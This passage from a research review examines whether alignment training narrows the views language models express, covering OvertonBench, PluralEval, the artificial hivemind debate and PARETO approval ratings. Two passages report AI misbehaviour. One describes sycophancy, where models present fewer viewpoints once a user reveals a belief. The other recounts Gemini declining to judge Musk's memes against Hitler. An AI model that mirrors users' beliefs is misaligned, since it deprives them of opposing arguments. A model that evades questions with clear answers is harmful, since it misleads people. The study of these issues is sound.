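Length also distorts lexical coverage. If a chat answer with 200 distinct word stems includes all 20 stems from a base answer, nothing is missing, yet the score is only 20/200, or 0.10. Semantic coverage avoids this problem, so it is better evidence, but it depends on GPT-4's judgement. Lake and colleagues reviewed a small number of GPT-4's quality ratings and generally agreed with its rankings.

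I think the helpfulness filter matters more for viewpoints.

 

The method counts an answer as lost only if GPT-4 rates it as helpful. GPT-4 may well give a low rating to a reply that argues for one unpopular position and ignores the rest, and then losing that reply looks like an improvement in quality. The method cannot distinguish a bad answer from a one-sided answer that some people believe is right.

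The category "both" is coarse as well. An answer qualifies if it gives information from each side, even if one side gets five paragraphs and the other a single dismissive sentence. The category also allows for only two sides, so it could not show the loss of two of the four inequality policies. Judging whether an answer puts a view well requires ratings from people who hold that view, which researchers have since collected for current models.

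Lake and colleagues measured coverage against the base model's answers rather than the views people hold, so they would not notice a view missing from the aligned model if the base model never expressed it either. They acknowledge this, and warn against assuming that aligned models will handle diverse views well when the stakes are high. They also tested no model above 7 billion parameters and excluded the kind of identity-related opinion question that Santurkar and colleagues used. The two studies can therefore both be right, because Llama 2 Chat may explain both sides of a dispute when it writes freely, and a similar model may still pick the same option every time on a survey.

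### Newer measurements of diversity and quality

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the diversity and quality of answers from the base and aligned versions of Llama-3-8B. The researchers took open-ended prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from each model. The base model's ten answers fell into an average of 8.13 groups with different meanings, compared with 2.58 for the aligned model. On quality, as scored by a separate reward model, the base model's answers averaged 1.28 and the aligned model's 7.62.

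Comparing 3.15 with 5.95 doesn't show that alignment gains more than it loses, because reward scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 points to every score would shrink the quality ratio to 1.56 without changing any predicted preference. The number of groups, in turn, can misrepresent how many views the replies cover. Ten replies that each set out all four inequality policies form one group, while ten replies that each back a single policy can form four. If the aligned model wrote the first set and the base model the second, the base model would look four times as diverse, although both sets cover the same views.

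*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer, larger model, Qwen3-14B, on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Ten answers to a question formed 9.26 groups on average before alignment and 3.58 after. All ten fell into one group for 1% of questions before alignment and 28.5% after. The grouping relied on shared word pairs, so paraphrases could count as different answers. The paper attributes the whole difference to alignment, but *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) points out that the models in such comparisons also differ in competence. A less competent model makes more varied mistakes, which raise its diversity score.

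Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the loss of mistakes from the loss of real variety. They followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training, took 16 answers per prompt and measured the average distance in meaning between them. On tasks with checkable answers, they repeated the measurement on the correct answers alone. If alignment only removed errors, the correct answers should have stayed as varied. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the fall in diversity remained among correct answers. The figure was 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming test and under 10% on another. They conclude that Lake and colleagues' quality-control explanation is partly right, and that how much it explains depends on the task.

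Contested questions have no answer key, so nobody can divide up the loss in the same way. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial issues written by people from many countries, diversity fell by 78% in the Olmo version trained to reason before answering. An LLM judge still preferred the final models' answers to the base model's more than 80% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their measures show how widely answers vary but cannot identify which perspectives were lost. They also checked how often answers to the same prompt contradicted each other. In the ordinary Instruct version, contradictions no longer outweighed agreement, which they read as a narrowing of stance. But ten balanced answers would not contradict each other either, so the model could have produced the same result by gathering viewpoints into one answer.

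### Does the preference stage cause the change?

Comparing a base model with its finished version shows the combined effect of several training stages, only some of which use preferences. In Olmo 3, the reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's diversity during supervised tuning, averaged over 15 tasks, and only another 4% during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues link the early loss to the training examples, which came from two other models. The Instruct version, which learned from a wider range of sources, lost 38% during supervised tuning and another 23% during DPO. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of pooling human votes, because some of the Instruct version's preference pairs came from GPT judges and the final reinforcement stage rewarded checkable answers.

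In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' stances changed during training. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat raised the neutral share of a small Llama model's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, raised the supportive share by 15 points and hardly changed the neutral share. These shifts matched the stances in the training data, where 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

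An answer of "both" may not be a sign of pluralism. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat is so neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A model can learn to give neutral answers by imitating these, without weighing any views. Their "neutral" category also combines answers that argue both sides with answers that decline to argue either.

Preference training on two widely used datasets changed stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as minimal to none, which somewhat understates it, since the supportive share on climate change rose by 20 points with the standard RLHF algorithm and by 27 with a variant of DPO. They explain that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mainly in style and seldom in stance. When they built pairs that took opposite sides, DPO changed the model's stance substantially, but standard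 RLHF still barely changed it, apparently because the KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Preference training therefore needs data in which raters choose between views to amplify majority preferences, and much of the available data does not offer that choice.

The results of *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) are consistent with this account. The paper applied preference training to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been aligned, and counted answers that differed in ways relevant to the task. The number did not fall sharply, and it sometimes rose. This comparison would not show any narrowing that occurred before the experiment.

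### Can the model still give the missing view when asked?

A model may leave a view out of its ordinary answers but still express it on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* using everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, for example one that puts individual choice first and one that puts the group first. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side, then asked them new questions both neutrally and with an instruction to take a particular side.

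With supervised tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions early in the first pass through the data. With more training, they also stopped following instructions to take the other side. RLHF and DPO had the same two effects, which were stronger with a weaker KL penalty. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in free text, until further training weakened that ability too.

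In most failures, the models could not identify which answer belonged to the requested side. Dierking and colleagues then trained the Llama model briefly to match answers to sides. Its ability to take either side on request rose from near zero to over 90%, while its neutral answers mostly kept their trained slant. Brief training was thus enough to recover a view that had become hard to reach. Some of the recovery may have occurred because the matching questions and the instructions were worded similarly.

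The training was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues do not present it as a model of how companies train their assistants. But it does expose a gap in the comparisons of Llama 2 and its successors, most of which used neutral prompts. A model that gathers views into balanced answers might or might not still be able to argue for each view separately, and counting its "both" answers would not show whether it can.

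## How much of the range of human views do current models express?

The most direct way to learn whether an answer represents a view is to ask people who hold it. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had about 1,200 Americans judge eight models. On average, a model's answer satisfied 39% of the opinion groups on a question. Other researchers also found views and ideas missing when they compared model output with Reddit discussions and human creative writing. The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as a separate view, and these measurements don't show how much of the gap comes from RLHF.

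### How OvertonBench counts views

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built OvertonBench, a benchmark of 60 questions. Fifteen are political, on subjects such as tariffs and the death penalty, and come from an earlier dataset on political slant. The other 45 come from PRISM and cover everyday values, for example "Is piracy theft?" The 1,208 participants matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person took three questions, so each question had about 60 participants.

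For each question, participants first wrote their own opinion in a sentence or two. They then read answers from eight models and rated each from 1 to 5 on "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" Finally, they voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

The votes determine the viewpoints. An algorithm adapted from Pol.is, an online system for mapping public opinion, puts people who voted alike in the same group and chooses the number of groups separately for each question. It found 7.1 groups on average for the values questions and 9.6 for the political ones. Each group counts as one viewpoint, and an answer covers that viewpoint if the group's mean rating is at least 4, meaning "mostly represented". For one answer to one question,

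$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\{\bar R_k\ge 4\},\qquad \text{Weighted coverage}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\mathbf{1}\{\bar R_k\ge 4\}$$

Here K is the number of groups, R̄ₖ is the mean rating in group k, nₖ is the number of people in that group, and N is the number of participants. The bold 1 equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions.

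One question asked whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Participants' votes sorted them into six groups. An answer that satisfied only the people who want stricter laws to reduce violence (61% of participants) and the people who accept some regulation but affirm gun rights (5%) would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, and a weighted coverage of about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini achieved these scores, while the other seven models satisfied none of the six groups.

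Unlike the "both" category that Lake and colleagues used, these ratings can reveal an answer that mentions a view only to dismiss it.

### What the eight models scored

The scores range from 0.350 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. The paper's abstract gives the range as 0.35–0.41. All the figures below are adjusted for differences in question difficulty.

| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted by group size | 15 political questions | 45 values questions |
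|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The overall level of the scores is more certain than the ranking of the models. In the first column, only Gemma's score differs from the average by more than chance would explain. The ranking also changes with the subject, since o4-mini did best on the political questions but second worst on the values questions, while DeepSeek V3 went from worst to best.

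Poole-Dayan and colleagues give two reference points. The lower is 0.169, the score of an answer that satisfies exactly one group on every question, and every model beat it. For the higher, they counted a group as covered if any of the eight answers satisfied it. This gave 0.687 (0.768 when weighted), so nearly a third of the groups were dissatisfied with all eight answers. A single answer combining all eight might score differently, because people rated each answer separately and might have rated it differently if it had also contained their opponents' case.

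Every model's weighted score is higher than its unweighted score, so the groups that models satisfied were larger than average. But seven of the eight models had weighted scores below 0.524, which is what an answer would score if it satisfied only the largest group on each question. Those seven were therefore not simply giving the majority's opinion in a form the majority recognised. This doesn't contradict the theory of preference collapse, because the majority among these participants may differ from the majority among the people whose ratings trained the models.

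### One-person groups and a high threshold

The scoring rule may explain some of the missed majorities. If 25 people in a group of 40 rate an answer 5 and the other 15 rate it 2, most members feel fully represented, but the mean is 3.9, below the 4 needed for the answer to cover their view. A group of one needs only a single rating of 4. The answer in the 40-person example would meet the paper's formal definition, which requires that a majority of a view's holders feel represented, so the mean is a stricter standard in such cases.

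Some groups have only one member. On a question about carbon emissions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate their method with three groups of 49, 8 and 3 people. o4-mini's answer argued for strict rules and satisfied only the group of 49, so its coverage was 0.33 and its weighted coverage was 0.82. Llama 4 Maverick recommended a balanced approach and satisfied only the three people who wanted one, so it scored 0.33 and 0.05. The full results list a fourth group for this question, and the published weights imply that it had one member. Including that person reduces both models' coverage from 0.33 to 0.25. On a question about diversity programmes, one of the four groups also seems to have had a single member, whose rating determined a quarter of each model's coverage.

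Tiny groups don't fully explain the low coverage, though. On universal basic income, no model satisfied more than two of the six groups, and the groups that any one model satisfied contained at most 8% of participants.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked that the groups correspond to real differences of opinion. Participants approved of 85% of the statements by members of their own group and disapproved of 6%. For statements by people outside it, they approved of 49% and disapproved of 38%. The algorithm formed the groups from these same votes, so some of this difference was inevitable. The team also lowered the threshold in steps from 4.0 to 3.6. The top three models stayed the same, but the ranking of the others changed noticeably.

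It is unclear whether one answer could score 1.0 in practice. A reader whose opinion is one of six in an answer might call it only partly represented, even if the answer states it fairly. Participants did not rate any answer written to satisfy every group, so the study does not show how much closer to 1.0 a better answer could score.

The list of views is also limited. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a benchmark can measure coverage only of the views its data collection captures, and that its makers should therefore say whose views they collected. All the OvertonBench participants were English-speaking and lived in the US. Even a view held by 1% of Americans has less than an even chance of appearing among 60 of them. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that studies of Overton pluralism report how much of the range a model covers without discussing which topics it leaves out.

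### Can a language model stand in for the raters?

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them. For each prediction, they gave Gemini a participant's written opinion and that person's ratings of the seven other answers to the same question. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70 error from using the average of the seven other ratings.

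The paper's main figure for the judge is a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated scores, where 1 would mean the same order. The team replaced one model's human ratings with predictions, recalculated the ranking, and repeated this for each model in turn. This makes a high correlation easy to reach, because seven of the eight models kept their human ratings each time. Ranking all eight by the paper's published predicted scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh in the human ratings and first in the judge's. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68.

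These tests used only the 15 political questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge as a first filter and having people rate the models that pass. The results support this use of the judge but no greater reliance on it. A developer who kept the judge's top four models would have kept three of the top four by human ratings.

### Coverage and perceived neutrality

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that there may be a trade-off between Overton pluralism and political neutrality, which several companies aim for. The dataset that supplied the political questions also has slant scores, from people who compared answers and judged which US party the answers favoured. All seven models that appear in both studies leaned towards the Democrats. In the revised paper, OvertonScores and neutrality have a correlation of −0.41, so the models that represented more groups tended to seem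 more slanted.

Seven models are too few to establish a relationship between coverage and perceived slant. In a sample this small, a correlation at least as strong as the observed −0.41 would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The correlation also depends entirely on o4-mini, which had both the highest coverage and the strongest perceived slant. Without that model, it is about +0.07.

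The two goals differ despite the correlation. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) gives the example of a refusal, which can have no slant and still win neither side's approval. A bland centrist answer can fail in the same way. On the carbon question, Llama 4 Maverick's balanced answer satisfied the three people who wanted balance but neither of the two larger groups.

### What happens when the user reveals a belief?

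OvertonBench asks its questions neutrally, but people often reveal their own opinion when they ask for advice. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects coverage. Its method, PluralEval, starts from about 1,200 Reddit threads on subjective questions. It splits the comments into claims that each make a single point and groups the claims that make the same point. It then counts how many of these points a model's answer expresses.

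Coverage fell systematically when the model had information about the user's beliefs. Mundada and colleagues call this a collapse of pluralism through sycophancy. In the inequality example, a model that sets out four policies when asked neutrally might concentrate on a basic income after the user says they support one. If so, scores from neutral questions overstate the range of views people encounter in conversation, and people who already have an opinion are the ones who miss out on opposing arguments.

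PluralEval needs no new participants for each model, but it lacks the direct human judgement that OvertonBench has. A model judges whether an answer expresses a claim, and the people who made the claim aren't asked whether the answer represents it fairly. The paper's peer reviewers asked for evidence that the matching of claims to answers is reliable and that higher scores correspond to people's perception of pluralism. Mundada and colleagues replied that they had since checked the matching against human judgement and that their findings held up. They also agreed to describe the results as specific to Reddit, after a reviewer pointed out that its users are disproportionately male and ideologically unrepresentative.

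Another objection was that PluralEval mostly treats a claim from a few comments like a much more popular one. The unweighted OvertonScore does the same. In a separate experiment, the models were inaccurate at ranking groups of claims by expected upvotes. This is a problem for Sorensen and colleagues' proposal that an answer should report how much support each view has, because a model that misjudges popularity would misreport that support.

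### Comparing models with individual people

Both benchmarks have to sort opinions into separate views before counting them. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) avoids this step by comparing model outputs with individual human responses. It uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. A model "reaches" a human response if at least one of its outputs falls within a set distance of it. That distance is the median distance from a human response to its 15th-nearest neighbour among the human responses.

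They illustrate the method with uses for a rope. Four people suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing and wearing the rope as a belt. A model's responses are lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. These cover three of the four human responses, all but the belt, so the model's coverage is 3/4. Two of its three responses are close to a human response, so its "in-boundary rate" is 2/3. The two measures correspond roughly to Wu and Bodhwani's coverage and validity.

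The most useful part of the design is a human benchmark. Yang and colleagues measured how much of one group's range of responses a second group of the same size covered, since even other people would not reproduce every response. Averaged over five models and two settings, the models covered 35% of the human responses when naming uses for common objects, 39% when listing words with unrelated meanings, and 47% when writing Harry Potter fan fiction. The second group of people covered about 89% on each task.

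On the other measure, an average of 94–98% of the models' outputs fell near a human response, compared with 90–93% for the second group of people. The models rarely wrote anything strange, but their outputs clustered around the most typical human responses and missed more of the unusual ones. In the fan fiction, the best-performing model was more likely to cover human passages with characters, settings and dialogue typical of the original books, and more likely to miss those with fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter universe.

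Part of the gap depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 increased coverage on the object task from 21% to 50%, while the in-boundary rate fell from 97% to 92%. Larger models had no consistent advantage. Pooling the outputs of several models helped less with each model added, and the combined outputs still covered less than the human group's did.

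These percentages depend heavily on the distance threshold. On the object task, the models covered 21% as much as the human group with a tighter threshold and 60% as much with a looser one. They covered less than people on every task at all three thresholds tested, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Yang and colleagues' 35–47% is close to the OvertonBench scores only by coincidence. OvertonBench scores each answer separately, while Yang and colleagues pooled many short outputs, which tests something closer to distributional pluralism. Their tasks also concern imagination more than political or moral opinion, and they tested only open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

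### Do different models give the same answers?

If models from different companies repeat the same ideas, switching assistants will not give a user a wider range of ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested for this repetition in *Artificial Hivemind*, using open-ended requests from real chatbot users. They measured the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, which is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

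In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time. They reported that the responses formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They called the general pattern of similar responses an artificial hivemind and warned that it could narrow human thought over the long term. They also collected 25 human ratings for each sampled response, which show how often people disagree about quality.

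In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these claims using responses from 43 of the original study's models and new responses from 15 mostly newer models. They found no collapse into two clusters. Three clustering methods almost always produced more, though the number varied widely by method. They also had a language model record what each metaphor compared time to. In the original data, 90.2% of responses compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to some form of weaving. The October 2026 revision of *Artificial Hivemind* describes weaving as a secondary cluster, which is closer to these counts.

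The correction changes how the repetition is described more than how much of it there is. A set of responses in which 90% mention a river is less varied than one split evenly between rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the responses are concentrated, but argue that the few alternatives matter because the models can already produce them. They also tested 11 other topics and found that time was among the least diverse, so the time example makes models look more repetitive than they usually are.

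Their second criticism is about the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt with responses to different prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Two answers to one question will almost always be more similar than that, since they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

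| Pairs of responses | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to a language model | 20% |
| Same prompt, different clusters of embeddings | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 is thus poor evidence that two responses express the same idea. But some effect remains, because the original pairs exceed this threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The comparison could even understate the effect, since the different-idea pairs also came from language models and the baseline therefore includes any style that models share when they write about the same topic.

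Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar responses to each request and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models on average. They read this as strong convergence, since all 50 would come from one model if the models were completely distinct. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the 50 would come from about 22 models if it made no difference which model wrote a response. Eight is nearer to the count for distinct models than to the count for interchangeable ones, but nobody knows what count to expect from 25 diverse writers.

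The largest gap in the original evidence is the lack of a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a crowd of human writers might do so very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human responses to three prompts but didn't use them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them. Yang and colleagues did compare models with people, and the models were clearly narrower. Their result makes it less likely that the hivemind effect merely reflects human habits, although they used different tasks and weaker models, and also relied on embeddings.

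### More variety from a different prompt

Jiang and colleagues tried one way of increasing variety without retraining, a sampling method called min-p. It made little difference, and they concluded that the remedy had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p may not increase diversity at all, and that one method's failure doesn't show that others would fail. They tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on 12 topics and 15 models, including a request for originality without clichés and an instruction to work out what most language models would write and then do something else.

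All five rewordings made the responses more varied by most embedding-based measures. The strongest, which cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, more than tripled one measure of how many dimensions the pooled responses used. It also produced the shortest responses, so extra length can't explain the gain.

The effect on ideas was smaller. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a language model could classify. The effective number of ideas, which discounts rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share of responses that the language model couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The experiment is good evidence that prompting can reduce repetition, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the new metaphors were any good, so it is unclear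 whether quality suffers. The experiment also provides little evidence about political or moral views.

### RLHF and the age of the models

None of these results isolates RLHF as the cause. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had people rate only finished assistants, so a model with an OvertonScore of 0.39 could have scored higher or lower before preference training. It may well have scored lower, since Llama 2's base model mostly gave short, one-sided answers. All five models in Yang and colleagues' study had also been instruction-tuned. Jiang and colleagues leave the causes of repetition to future research and list pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination among the candidates. Any of these could also make different companies' models similar. For example, developers train on much of the same public text.

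To measure the effect of preference training, researchers would have to rate the same model's answers before and after training, keeping the questions and answer length constant. OvertonBench is suitable for this, and other researchers have since used it to test models trained to cover more views.

All eight models with human OvertonScores came out by the spring of 2025, and their developers have since released successors. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used their automated judge to score three later models on the political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of all. These scores are only a rough indication, given how badly the judge misplaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they show no sign of a large improvement.

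The evidence that repetition persisted is better. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are both newer than any model in the original hivemind study. The average similarity between one model's responses to the same prompt was 0.805, in line with what Jiang and colleagues found for the older models.

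## Do people rate answers that include opposing views as better or worse?

On political questions, Americans rate a short answer that gives both sides slightly below one that argues only for their own side, and well above one that argues only for the other side. The best evidence is PARETO, a dataset of ratings from 7,434 people that Stray, Yang and colleagues released in 2026 with *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Studies of longer conversations give more mixed results, partly because the chatbots differed in warmth as well as balance.

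### How PARETO collected its ratings

Stray and colleagues chose 20 contested US policy issues, including abortion, gun control and a universal basic income. For each issue, they sorted people into two sides by their answers to a standard survey question, such as "Should abortion be legal?" They also collected ten questions per issue, almost all from Reddit posts, with wording that ranged from neutral to hostile. One neutral question is "Do you agree or disagree with the death penalty?", and a more pointed one is "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

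Each of the 200 questions received eight answers of about 150 words. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and then condensed the two into a balanced answer. Each balanced answer had four paragraphs: an opening, two paragraphs of equal length that each covered one side, and a closing that discussed the trade-offs without taking a position. The "for" side came first in half of the balanced answers.

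Participants stated their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". The team converted the ratings to numbers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree) and averaged them for each side. A score of 0.68 is therefore an average rating between "neither agree nor disagree" (0.5) and "agree" (0.75), not the percentage of people who approved.

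### Maximum equal approval

These are the average approval scores over all 20 issues. The last column gives the share of issues on which each type of answer best met the team's definition of neutrality.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Most neutral on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT-5.4) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% of issues |
| Conservative only (GPT-5.4) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Liberal only (GPT-5.4) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
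| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

The definition is called maximum equal approval, and applying it takes two steps. The first is to discard every answer that some other answer beats on one side without doing worse on the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, where any gain in approval from one side costs approval from the other. The second step is to choose the answer on the frontier whose two scores are closest:

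$$y^*=\arg\min_{y\in\mathcal{P}}\,\left|s_1(y)-s_2(y)\right|$$

Here 𝒫 is the frontier, and s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores for answer y.

The averages in the table show why both steps are necessary. Grok's default answer and the balanced answer both have a gap of 0.01 between the two sides, but the balanced answer scores higher with each side, so Grok's is not on the frontier. Claude's default answer is on the frontier because it scores 0.70 with the liberal side, slightly above the balanced answer's 0.69. It fails the second step because its gap is 0.06, compared with 0.01 for the balanced answer.

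When Stray and colleagues applied the rule to each issue separately, the balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and was the final choice for 12. On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on hate speech and school vouchers reached 0.70 with both sides.

The averages are more reliable than the 60% figure. About 186 people rated each type of answer on each issue, or roughly 93 per side if the sides were equal. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between the sides would have a standard error of about 0.04. An error of that size is enough to change which of two similar answers appears to have the smaller gap on a given issue.

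### What does a second viewpoint cost?

Liberals and conservatives each gave the balanced answer 0.06 points less approval than an answer on their own side, a drop of about 8%, but at least 0.20 points more than an answer on the opposite side. Conservatives rated it 0.08 points higher than GPT-5.4's default answer, while liberals rated it 0.03 lower, so explicit balance mostly helped conservatives, who liked the default less than liberals did.

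Some of the 8% loss may have come from the balanced answer's shorter case for the reader's position. A one-sided answer used all 150 words for that position, while the balanced answer gave it one short paragraph. Readers may have minded the arguments GPT-5.4 cut from their side more than the opposing ones it added. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test an answer that keeps the full case for one side and adds the other side's case.

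The loss was much larger on two issues. When the answer included both sides, conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion and liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Because both sides had equal space, Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to readers who disapproved of including the other side at all. Equal space doesn't guarantee equally good arguments, so some readers may instead have thought the answer argued their own side badly. But at least one participant did reject the format outright, writing of a balanced answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

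Participants also explained what they liked and disliked. Those who strongly disliked an answer complained about its clarity 20% of the time if it was balanced and 10% if it was a default, and about false balance 10% and 6% of the time. Across all answers, both complaints were about equally common for the two formats, because participants strongly disliked only 4% of balanced answers, compared with 7% of defaults. Clarity complaints come to about 0.8% of all balanced answers and 0.7% of all defaults, and false balance complaints come to about 0.4% of each. Balanced answers may still be slightly less clear, since people who liked an answer praised its clarity 72% of the time if it was balanced and 82% if it was a default.

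Of the people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 45% called it one-sided. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect, in which people with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

### The objection to counting viewpoints

Stray and colleagues object to measuring coverage alone, because adding one group's view may lower another group's approval and longer answers are harder to read. They criticize the OvertonScore because, as they describe it, the score always improves when an answer includes more perspectives.

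The objection applies better to a plain count of views than to the OvertonScore, which rests on readers' own ratings and can fall if extra material makes a group feel poorly represented. PARETO supports the first half of the objection, though the balanced answer also shortened the case for the reader's own view. It cannot test the second half because all the answers were about the same length.

Because of the two-sided format, PARETO's results also provide little guidance on how readers would rate an answer with four views, and no evidence about one with six or more. A 150-word answer to the inequality question that set out all four policies would have fewer than 40 words for each, even without an introduction. Readers might find it thin, or they might prefer it to an answer that reduced the question to two camps.

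### Can approval punish a defensible view?

Someone who favours coverage can argue that judging answers by approval is worse, because it can reward leaving views out. In PARETO, each side's favourite answer was the one that left out the other side's case. Maximum equal approval counteracts this by requiring similar scores from both sides. It also gives a small side the same weight as a large one, but this protects a minority only if researchers recognise it as a side. Each side's score is an average, so a larger faction within a side counts for more.

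Stray and colleagues accept that choosing the sides is difficult and suggest a method from the theory of fair representation. If an answer has room for k positions, the method guarantees a place to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. In the inequality example, an answer with room for four positions would guarantee a place only to groups of at least 25%, so only to the 55% who want a higher minimum wage. The 15% who favour a basic income would be guaranteed a place only if the answer had room for at least seven. A view held by 2% of people would have no realistic chance of a place, even if the evidence for it were good. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable view is broader, because a view can qualify through either its support or its evidence.

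People can also approve of answers that are untrue. PARETO mostly avoids this problem by asking about policies that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, and leaving out factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. Stray and colleagues expect equal approval to encourage accuracy, since each side would object to the other's misleading arguments, but they have not tested this. In the Free Systems essay *AI's Political Architecture*, the political economist Andrew Hall describes what can go wrong on a question with a clear answer. In February 2024, someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that this was for each person to decide.

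Another criticism is that treating two sides equally may preserve an unjust status quo if one side is much more powerful. Stray and colleagues answer that the less powerful side is often the smaller one, so equal weighting helps it, and that openly favouring one side would drive the other to a different source of information. They don't rule out that unequal weights would sometimes be better.

Asking people about fairness does not avoid these problems. When Stray and colleagues compared ratings of the statement "This AI response is fair", the balanced answer scored up to 2% lower on average than an answer on the reader's own side. People considered an answer that argued only for their position about as fair as one that presented both sides. Ratings of all the statements correlated with one another, and the team concludes that they measure a single underlying attitude to the answer.

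### Do people prefer answers without a slant?

PARETO participants saw only one answer per issue, whereas RLHF usually learns from comparisons. An earlier project by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall did use comparisons. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the project collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 Americans, covering 24 models and 30 political topics. Both Democrats and Republicans thought that nearly all the models' answers favoured the Democrats.

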